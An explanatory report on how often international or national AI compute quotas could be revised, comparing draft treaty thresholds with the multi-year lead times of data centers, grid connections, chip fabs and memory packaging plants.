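# How often compute quotas can be revised when data centers and chip fabs take years to build

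## What a compute quota is and why its timing is difficult

A compute quota limits how much processing power, or "compute", a state or firm may own or use for AI. Advanced AI models need a great deal of compute, which comes from specialized chips that only a few companies can make. Governments can find, count and withhold these chips more easily than software or ideas. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for AI treaties published since 2023 and found that most start from a limit on compute.

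No international compute quota is in force. A few draft agreements exist, some national laws include compute thresholds, and since the summer of 2026 there has been a debate in the United States about how much compute its leading AI companies should use to build better models.

AI companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. The two overlap because companies also run their own models to write research code and generate data for the next round of training.

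Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP counts the operations in a job, such as a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast the hardware works. Draft quotas use FLOP to limit the size of a job and FLOP/s to limit the capacity of the hardware.

A third unit, the H100-equivalent, is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If we assume for this example that they run at 40 percent of their top speed, they perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days.

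### Hardware quotas and use quotas

A hardware quota limits the capacity that someone owns or has installed. For example, a hypothetical quota might allow a state at most two million H100-equivalents in operation on December 31, 2030. A use quota limits what the hardware may be used for. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one for US companies in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15 percent of its compute for capabilities R&D, which means training stronger models and running the experiments, data work and internal inference that support that training.

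The distinction matters for timing because hardware owners can comply with a lower use quota much faster than with a lower hardware quota. An owner has to switch off chips, sell them, or leave a half-finished building empty to meet a lower hardware quota, but can meet a lower use quota by giving the same chips other work. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities R&D from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, without changing the number of chips. Regulators could also monitor use at short intervals. On the proposal's website, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company publish its allocation every two weeks and that an outside auditor check it.

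The reallocation can still cost the company money, because a cluster financed for training may earn less in other work. Selling the extra inference pays for the building only if customers want it at a high enough price.

### Revision interval, notice period and lead time

The revision interval is the time between two scheduled decisions on the size of the quota. The notice period is the time between a decision and the day it takes effect. A regulator can set the two separately, though people often treat them as one choice ("a four-year quota"). The table compares two schemes, one with annual decisions and four years' notice, the other with a decision every four years and no notice.

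| Date of decision | Annual decisions, four years' notice: takes effect | Decisions every four years, no notice: takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | January 2031 | January 2027 |
| January 2028 | January 2032 | no decision |
| January 2029 | January 2033 | no decision |
| January 2030 | January 2034 | no decision |
| January 2031 | January 2035 | January 2031 |

Lead time is the time from deciding to build or order something until it works. Suppose a firm starts a data center in January 2029, with a lead time of three years. The annual scheme is safer for the firm, even though it involves more frequent decisions, because the firm has known since January 2028 which quota will apply when the data center opens in January 2032. Under the other scheme, the quota changes without warning in January 2031, two years into construction.

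The drawback of that safety is that the quota in force in January 2032 is based on what officials knew in January 2028. Annual meetings don't shorten that delay, but they do ensure that each year's quota is based on information one year newer than the last.

### Draft agreements and their thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four of the eight concentrate on verification and leave the numbers open. The other four name thresholds:

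- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, design what they call a pause button for large training runs.
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the advance towards AI that far exceeds human ability.
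- Miotti and colleagues wrote *A Narrow Path* (2025).
- Aguirre wrote *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | license above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, prohibition above 10¹⁹ |
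| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | license above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, prohibition above 10²⁰ |

The proposed compute thresholds for prohibiting training differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest, from Scher and colleagues, would prohibit a new run on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the threshold low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their draft also sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

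At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, Miotti's speed limit prohibits clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre's prohibits those above about 100,000. Miotti's speed limit is much tighter than the limit on total compute, because a cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's speed limit would need about four months.

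Each of these figures limits a single training run or concentration of chips. None is strictly a quota on a state's total, because a state could have many runs or clusters that each stay under the limit. MIRI's draft and the pause-button proposal come closer to quotas, since both include caps on chip manufacture. Al Ramiah and colleagues list compute usage quotas among the rules that a global regime might set.

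Older proposals mostly set lower thresholds. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, they range from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). Miotti co-wrote both an early proposal and a later one, and the threshold above which they regulate training rose from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, so something else must have raised it, perhaps the size of the models that companies had since released.

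Governments have so far used compute thresholds for milder purposes than limiting the size of training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The US AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports country by country, came closer to an international quota, but the government withdrew it in May 2025 before firms had to comply.

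### The American debate of late 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for "pacing" AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level appears in a jurisdiction. They would start with US rules and extend them abroad later.

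An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls limits on inputs such as compute the most representative version of pacing so far, though it also finds "countless proposals" and no settled form. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He describes it as going faster when security and institutions can cope and slowing down when they cannot. A compute limit that served this purpose would have to rise and fall accordingly.

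Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, would prefer to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, rather than cap compute, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation, one of them pacing, but gives no values for the thresholds.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He too left the first limit and its starting date open, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* (2026). With capability limits, regulators would not have to convert compute into capability, but a company ordering chips for 2030 would have no figure to plan around.

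### How often the drafts would change their limits

Almost everyone who proposes a compute threshold accepts that it must change, but they differ widely on how often. Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty proposal would have member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler, in their 2024 work on training thresholds, argue for revision as often as "every couple of months".

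Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to meet regularly and regulators to have the power to act quickly. They point to the AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the threshold by delegated act, without taking the whole law back through Parliament. They suggest that the panel could run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed. The timing of revisions would then depend on when a lab produces such a model, so someone building a data center or chip fab could not know the dates in advance.

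MIRI's draft agreement has an emergency clause and allows changes after it takes effect. It gives control to a small Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to modify when few parties have to consent.

The draft agreements address how quickly an authority can decide, but none found so far links revision dates to the time it takes to build a data center, a power connection or a chip factory (fab). This is probably because the drafters were thinking mainly about training runs, which a developer can redesign at fairly low cost before they start. If an agreement also caps chip production or installed capacity, every revision affects construction projects too, and the drafts offer little guidance on how much notice builders should get.

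### The conflict between builders and regulators

A company that builds a data center pays for land, power equipment and chips long before it receives any revenue from customers. Much of this is sunk cost, money it cannot recover if it cancels the project. If a new rule then forbids it to use the capacity, the data center becomes a stranded asset, meaning it loses most of its value before it has earned back what the company spent on it. Builders and their lenders therefore want to know the compute allocation for the whole construction period and preferably for some years of operation after it.

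A regulator who wants to limit AI capability has to keep lowering the compute quota, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year. A quota fixed in H100-equivalents therefore permits more capable AI every year. Cuts can leave builders with capacity they are not allowed to use. An increase at short notice does not cause this problem, since firms still need the full lead time to build the extra capacity.

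MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms to slow the growth in what a given amount of compute can do. If that worked, compute limits could stay unchanged for longer, but the draft acknowledges that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. A less drastic arrangement would fix the hardware quota years ahead and revise a use quota every few months. The builder would then know how many chips it may own in 2031, but not how much training it may do with them, and a bank asked to finance a training cluster will want to know both.

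## How long data centers and their power supply take

The fastest US builders finish a large AI data center in about two years, but a new grid connection takes about four years on average. How far ahead a builder needs to know its quota depends largely on whether it can avoid waiting for a grid connection.

The largest sites now reach a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough power for about a million US homes. A site of that size holds about a million H100-equivalents, so two such sites would use up the two-million quota in the earlier example.

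### The steps and how they overlap

*How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) collects US industry figures for how long the grid connection, the transformers and the building shell take. The figures for the later steps come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large data centers by satellite.

| Step | Duration | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | varies by local government | grid request |
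| Grid connection, from request to delivery | 4 years on average | everything except running the chips |
| Large power transformers | 2 to 4 years from order | grid connection, shell |
| Building shell | 18 to 24 months | grid connection, transformers, chip orders |
| Cooling | within about 5 months of the roof | interior work, racks |
| Chips and network | about 3 months from the first racks | cooling, work on other buildings |
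| Testing and late equipment | up to 4 months more | work on other buildings |

A data center builder needs building and water permits, as well as air-quality permits because backup diesel generators pollute. Requirements differ so much between local governments that a national average would be of little use to a builder. Local opposition can also stop a project. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank is preparing a site for OpenAI, has banned future data centers.

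The grid wait starts when the developer asks the utility for power and ends when the utility can deliver it. The utility has to study the load, plan transmission upgrades, buy equipment, obtain approvals and build the line and substation. Lovely takes the four-year average from the property firm JLL. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. It has grown because developers request gigawatts at a time for AI data centers and because many more developers are requesting power. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, even a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average. The Texas grid operator had requests from large users for about 410 GW in April 2026, though much of that capacity will probably never be built.

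Transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the site can use. If the utility buys them, the wait for a grid connection already includes their delivery time. The developer has to order the transformers on its own side of the connection separately and early, because they can take twice as long to arrive as the building shell takes to construct.

Epoch AI assumes that the interior, racks and network take 150 days to finish after the roof is on, unless satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is still missing. That looks optimistic for New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, one building had its roof in May 2025 and began operating around December. Two later buildings took about nine months, partly because of unfinished cooling equipment. These dates are also estimates, because satellite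 images can't show when servers start running.

Installing the racks takes little time if the chips have arrived. At a campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle delivered the first racks for OpenAI in June 2025, and the first building was running in late September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

### Measured construction times

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 large US data centers. The time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

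For each site, the researchers look for the dates when land clearing or construction is first visible, when operation begins, and when total power reaches 1 GW. They combine satellite images with permits and company statements. Coarse images arrive about every three days and show when the ground changes. Sharper but less frequent images let the researchers count chillers and cooling towers and calculate how much computing equipment these could cool. The power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and the dates are within six months just as often.

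In November 2025 all the 1 GW dates were still forecasts, and five of them fell between January and July 2026. Later records can be used to check them, but these give only IT power, the part available to the computing equipment, whereas the 1 GW mark refers to total power, including cooling. To get the total, Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. The table uses those factors and includes Colossus 2, a Memphis site that belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with dates from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

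| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW, as forecast in 2025 | 1 GW, from later records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | February 2026 | June 2026 (16 months) |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | January 2026 | March 2026 (25 months) |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | July 2026 | by November 2026 (at most 29 months) |

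The other two forecasts were that Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, would reach 1 GW in March and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio would in May. Neither had done so in Epoch AI's latest figures, which put their IT power at 636 and 676 MW. The delays at Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are small enough that they could be measurement error. But nobody has yet confirmed the 12 months at the fast end of the range, and about two years is a better figure for a well-run project. Some projects take longer. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana had no computing capacity in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects its first in January 2028.

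### Why other published figures differ

Some of the disagreement comes from when people start counting. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024 and reports seven buildings running seven months later. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing, in February 2024, and gets 16 months for the same seven buildings.

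The end point used to measure build time matters as much. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Colossus 2 took six months to reach 200 MW, against about 15 months for rival clusters. Neither figure can be used directly to plan a gigawatt campus, because 200 MW is only a fifth of that capacity.

The four-year grid wait starts when the developer requests power, which may be long before it clears any land. Companies that broke ground in early 2024 had probably made their requests when the queue was much shorter. A company applying now faces a longer queue, so the construction records probably understate how long a new project on the same site would take.

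Epoch AI's sample is also biased toward projects that succeed. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely, so it leaves out developers still waiting for utility power. Even projects that qualify can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of a site in Wisconsin in January 2025, and the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven planned buildings to three or four. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft then took an adjacent 900 MW site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

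### China, Europe and the Gulf

*Nvidia CEO says data centers take about 3 years to construct* (Paoli, 2025) reports Jensen Huang's view that China has a large advantage in construction and energy. Huang said that in China "they can build a hospital in a weekend". Nvidia sells chips to American builders and would profit if they built faster.

Construction at one large Chinese site doesn't appear to have been faster than in the United States. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, and the first AI building started operating 20 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The American site at New Carlisle took 16 months and had 398 MW of IT power at that point, compared with Horinger's 42 MW. After 34 months, Horinger had reached 170 MW. Its buildings take about two years from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, and a similar building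 at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days, both close to American times. Chip supply, rather than construction, may be what is delaying Huawei, so we can't infer from these times how fast China could build if it had enough chips.

China has an advantage over the US in power supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty GW is about 5 percent of generating capacity in the US, 2.5 percent in China, 25 percent in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the UK. Where supply is large, a builder is less likely to have to wait for a new power plant, but connecting the site can still be slow because it needs lines and a substation.

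The Sines campus in Portugal had no AI capacity in October 2024 and about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. Epoch AI projects 470,000 for September 2027. Sines would then have taken almost three years to reach about half a gigawatt, longer than New Carlisle took to reach a full gigawatt. A site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates had no capacity in June 2025, and Epoch AI projects 250,000 H100-equivalents there by December 2026 and two million by January 2028. That site would grow about as fast as the fast American ones. Two sites are too few to establish regional averages, but they are a reason not to base an international notice period on American projects alone.

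North America's share of the power in proposals for giant data centers fell from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026). The share for Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14 to 21 percent.

### Why the largest site can double every seven months

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. At that rate, the record grows 3.3-fold a year, or about elevenfold in the two years it takes to build one site. The trend rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data within plausible errors, most estimates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

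Epoch AI found in September that power at the largest site has doubled about every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster than power because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Under a quota measured in H100-equivalents, a building with a fixed power supply can therefore hold more capacity if its owner installs the chips later.

The power record for data centers can be broken every few months because companies build many sites at once, each larger than the last. Most of the very large sites due by 2028 are already visible from the air, so a regulator can roughly estimate how much capacity will open over the next two years. Lowering a hardware quota with less than two years' notice would affect buildings already under construction. The three sites that should set power records in 2028 have about half the power expected from the past trend, though Epoch AI calls this only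 weak evidence of a slowdown.

### The critical path for a 1 GW campus

A project's critical path is the chain of steps in which any delay pushes back the finishing date. Suppose a US company decides in month 0 to build a 1 GW campus on empty land and asks for grid power the same day.

| Step | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | month 0 | month 48 |
| Site and permits | month 0 | month 6 |
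| Transformers on the company's side | month 6 | month 42 |
| Shells of the first buildings | month 6 | month 27 |
| Interior and cooling of the first buildings | month 27 | month 29 |
| Shells, interiors and cooling of the other buildings | month 15 | month 38 |
| Racks, network and testing | month 48 | month 51 |

The six months for permits is an assumption. The times for shells and transformers come from the middle of Lovely's ranges. The other buildings follow the first by nine months, the time New Carlisle took to go from first operation to 1 GW. Installing every rack in three months is optimistic for a whole campus, because it requires a stock of chips ready for delivery and a utility that supplies the full gigawatt at once.

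The grid connection sets the opening date. The buildings are ready in month 38 and stand empty for ten months, a risk Lovely warns contractors about, so a sensible company would start them later. To have everything ready for the racks in month 48, it must order the transformers by month 12 and start the first building shells by month 16. Until then it has spent money mainly on land, permits and studies.

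The company therefore needs 51 months' notice to know its quota before it asks for power, but only 39 months' notice to know it before its first very large order, because the transformers take 36 months and the racks another three. A seven-year grid wait raises the first figure to 87 months. The second stays at 39 as long as the company can wait to place its orders, so a long queue delays the project without lengthening the expensive part of it.

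### How on-site power changes the answer

A company can avoid the grid queue by generating its own electricity, usually with natural gas turbines. The owner of the Colossus 2 data center put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. In early September 2025, several turbines were in place but not fully connected. By mid-October they appeared to be connected, and the first cluster was running. The project also started with an existing building, which saved most of the time needed to build the first shell.

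Abilene started with on-site gas and now uses grid power as well. According to Uptime Intelligence, the largest proposals in the first half of 2026 still relied entirely on their own generation, while combinations of grid and on-site power were becoming more common. Some operators can get grid power sooner by agreeing to cut their demand sharply during the 1 to 5 percent of the time when the grid is under most strain.

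The next table changes the power supply in the example and keeps the six months for permits throughout.

| Case | 1 GW in operation | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power, seven-year wait | month 87 | grid connection |
| Grid power, four-year wait | month 51 | grid connection |
| On-site power, transformers in three years | month 45 | transformers |
| On-site power, transformers in two years | month 41 | buildings |
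| On-site power and an existing building, at the speed of Colossus 2 | month 22 | power and cooling equipment |

On-site power saves only six months in the third case because the generators' output also has to pass through transformers. Sites with many small generators can use smaller transformers, which may arrive sooner.

All three on-site cases assume that the turbines arrive in time. Lovely reports long waits for generators but gives no figure, and a company with turbines already on order is in a very different position from one that has just joined the queue. In the example, a company that orders turbines in month 6 can wait up to 32 months for delivery without losing time, because the last buildings aren't ready until month 38. If delivery takes more than 42 months, the average grid connection would have been at least as fast.

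On-site power changes the total lead time much more than it changes the notice that protects large orders. If transformers take three years to arrive, the company still places its first very large order 39 months before opening. If they take two years, it starts building the shells 35 months before opening. Only the Colossus 2 case is much shorter, at about 16 months from land clearing to 1 GW, but few companies have a suitable empty building and turbines at hand.

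## How long chip fabs, memory and packaging capacity take

The 51-month example assumed that enough chips would be available when the racks went in. If they aren't, the data center has to wait for the chip industry to expand, which can take longer than building the campus. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, needs two to three years to build a new fab and another one to two years to raise its output to the planned level. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave those figures in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

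### From an empty site to a usable chip

A fab starts as a shell around a cleanroom, a space with almost no dust in the air. The owner then installs tools, the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. A large fab can have about 2,000 tools, each with around 50 connections to utilities and process supplies, according to the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

The next step is qualification, in which engineers run trial wafers until enough of the chips work and the customer accepts them. This takes about a year with a new manufacturing process. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said TSMC planned trial production of its A14 generation for 2027 and volume production for 2028. A new fab that uses a proven process should need less time.

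Even in a running fab, a wafer takes months to process. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in the second quarter of 2026, much of it presumably unfinished wafers. The examples below assume four months from blank wafer to packaged chip.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply it with data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory in one unit. Different plants handle these steps, and the step with the least capacity limits how many AI chips the industry can deliver. In July 2026 Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

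### What the published construction times include

The largest set of figures comes from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces more recent estimates from Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on almost 300 fabs.

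| Figure | Counted from | Counted to | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerWey, 1990–2020 | start of construction | production | 654 days (21 months) | 736 days (24 months), all of the Americas |
| VerWey, 2010–2020 | start of construction | production | 642 days (21 months) | 918 days (30 months) |
| Exyte, construction only | start of construction | fab can start wafers | 13 months | 24 months |
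| Exyte, whole project | permits and design | fab can start wafers | 19 months | 38 months |

VerWey's figures exclude permitting, which took 12 to 18 months for larger US fabs, according to a 2017 White House report cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Adding that time to the 918 days gives 42 to 48 months, more than Exyte's 38. The two totals are compatible because Exyte allows design and construction to overlap by up to six months, and Congress has since exempted some fabs from federal environmental review.

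The gap in Taiwan, where Exyte's 13 months of construction is eight months less than VerWey's average, is harder to explain. It may exist because a fab can start wafers before it sells chips. Exyte's numbers deserve less weight than a published dataset because they come from a conference talk in which an executive recommended digital planning tools as a way for Western builders to catch up. VerWey's averages are an imperfect guide to today's fabs because they mix small, older fabs with leading-edge ones and exclude expansions of existing sites, which are often how TSMC and Samsung add capacity.

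Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) gives an even shorter figure, citing a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC has cut its overseas building time from about six quarters to four or five. This probably covers only the building itself, since TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but volume production there will start more than a year later.

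### Planned and actual dates since 2020

| Plant | Start | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | announced 2020, construction from 2021 | late 2024 (actual) |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | building complete by April 2026 | third quarter of 2027 (earlier plan: 2028) |
| TSMC Tainan, additional 3-nanometer fab | announced October 2026 | first half of 2028 (plan) |
| SK Hynix Indiana, HBM packaging | groundbreaking August 2026 | third quarter of 2029 (plan) |
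| TSMC Arizona, fifth phase | groundbreaking December 2026 | no public date |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four years to go from announcement to volume production (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, 2026). The first tools arrived in 2022 (The Korea Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push*, 2026), so installing them, qualifying the process and starting volume production took about two years.

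TSMC expects the same work at the second fab to take only about a year. Hartware reported that tool installation would begin in October 2026, and it was under way that month, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). TSMC had planned to start production in 2028 but moved the date up because American customers asked for chips sooner, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*.

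That change of date matters for a quota because TSMC can adjust a fab's opening to demand even after construction has begun. It can also limit its losses by delaying the tools, which are the most expensive part. Exyte estimates that the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of the more than $20 billion cost of a leading-edge fab. A company that has finished the building but not installed the tools has therefore spent perhaps a quarter of the money, though it may already have ordered some of the tools.

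TSMC plans to start production in Tainan 15 to 20 months after its announcement, close to Exyte's figure of 19 months for Taiwan. TSMC may have started preparing the site before it told investors.

SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, expects its Indiana plant to take three years from groundbreaking to volume production. The cleanroom should open in the second half of 2028 and volume production should follow a year later, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The plant will stack and test memory chips from wafers shipped from South Korea rather than make its own wafers, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix starts work on US$4 billion Indiana AI memory hub*. So a packaging plant on a new American site can take about as long to build as a wafer fab. The US government finalized the plant's subsidy in December 2024, 20 months before the groundbreaking.

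### Why a data center quota changes chip orders

Fab owners decide how much to build by estimating how many chips data centers will need. TSMC said on its January 2026 investor call that customers now start working with it at least two to three years in advance, according to SemiWiki's transcript. TSMC also asks the cloud companies that buy from its customers about their plans, and it checks the buildings, locations and racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

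Wei doesn't fully trust the forecasts, because every customer is optimistic about its own growth. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," he told investors in July. In January he said he was "very nervous" about whether the AI demand was real, because TSMC was about to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in a single year, Tom's Hardware reported. Purchase commitments from buyers such as Nvidia cover part of this risk. A hardware quota would give TSMC an upper limit on demand, but only while the regulator kept to it.

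A small change in a hardware quota can cause a much larger percentage change in chip orders, because the quota limits the total stock of chips, while fabs sell only the chips that owners buy each year to expand that stock or replace old ones. Suppose a quota rises from 2.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 to 2.6 million a year later, and owners replace a fifth of the old stock during the year. Owners who fill the quota would order 1.0 million H100-equivalents that year, 0.6 million for growth and 0.4 million for replacement. Lowering the 2031 quota by 0.1 million, or about 4%, would reduce those orders by 10%.

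| Quota for the end of 2031 | Change from the plan | Chips bought in 2031 | Change from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | none | 1.0 million | none |
| 2.3 million | −12% | 0.7 million | −30% |
| 2.0 million | −23% | 0.4 million | −60% |

Owners might make the drop smaller by replacing old chips sooner to save electricity. But newer chips provide more computing capacity per wafer, so a fixed quota measured in H100-equivalents requires fewer wafers every year.

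A fab sells to many countries, so its owner cares mainly about the worldwide total of the quotas. If one state's quota falls and another's rises by the same amount, data center builders in the first state lose out, but the fab's sales barely change. A use quota also affects fabs less than a hardware quota, because firms that can't use chips for training may still want them for serving customers.

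### How easily the plants can make something else

Leading-edge wafer fabs are fairly flexible. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines make chips for phones, cars and AI data centers, as well as the base layer of HBM stacks. The company is converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production and can shift some work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. Ordinary server processors (CPUs) and AI processors (GPUs) use the same leading-edge technologies, and TSMC already decides with its customers how to divide wafers between the two.

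Finding buyers for the other products would be harder. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and phones 21 percent, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Assuming AI chips account for 50 of those 68 points, a 30 percent drop in AI orders would cut TSMC's revenue by 15 percent. Phone chip sales would have to rise by about 70 percent to replace that revenue alone. CPU sales might not help, since Wei attributes their recent growth to AI data centers.

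Two things would soften the fall in demand. First, scarce memory has raised the price of phones and computers and reduced demand for the cheaper ones, so some of that demand should return if AI data centers bought less memory. Second, chipmakers have a backlog. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, and SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. TSMC and SK Hynix both benefit when investors believe these forecasts, but if the forecasts are right, a modest cut before 2030 would mostly shorten the queue for chips, while the same cut in 2031 could leave new fabs without enough orders.

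Memory plants are probably less flexible. HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, so the wafer fabs could presumably make other DRAM after some changes. The lines that stack the chips have fewer other uses, because suppliers design HBM to work closely with particular AI processors. Much of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, which it built up largely for AI chips, likely also has fewer other uses.

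These specialized plants cost much less than the wafer fabs. SK Hynix is spending a little over $4 billion in Indiana, while a 2-nanometer fab costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026). Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items make up 10 to 20 percent of TSMC's 2026 investment budget. The assets most likely to become stranded are therefore a fairly small part of total investment, though a company that makes mainly memory could still suffer badly.

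### How much notice a fab investor needs

The next table combines Exyte's times with TSMC's one to two years of ramp-up. It adds four months to process and package the chips and three months to install them in a data center. For fabs, the last column counts from the start of construction, which is month 14 in the United States and month 6 in Taiwan.

| Project | Months from decision to planned output | Months from first large spending to planned output |
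|---|---|---|
| US data center, four-year grid wait | 51 | 39 |
| Fab in Taiwan | 38 to 50 | 32 to 44 |
| Fab in the United States | 57 to 69 | 43 to 55 |

A fab in Taiwan requires about as much notice of the quota as an American data center. A fab in the United States requires 6 to 18 months more if its owner wants to know the quota before deciding to build.

The fab owner would like to know demand even further ahead, because the tools have to pay for themselves. An analyst on TSMC's April call expected some equipment for the 3-nanometer process, which began ramping up in late 2022, to be fully depreciated by 2027. If tools take five years to pay off, the owner would want to forecast demand for seven to nine years from the decision to build.

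A regulator shouldn't fix a data center quota that far ahead. With the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the same quota would after five years allow work that would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. Fab owners also need a firm number less than data center builders do, because they already invest on uncertain forecasts and can delay tools or sell part of their output to other industries. A provisional worldwide total for the years beyond the data center notice period would give them most of what they need.

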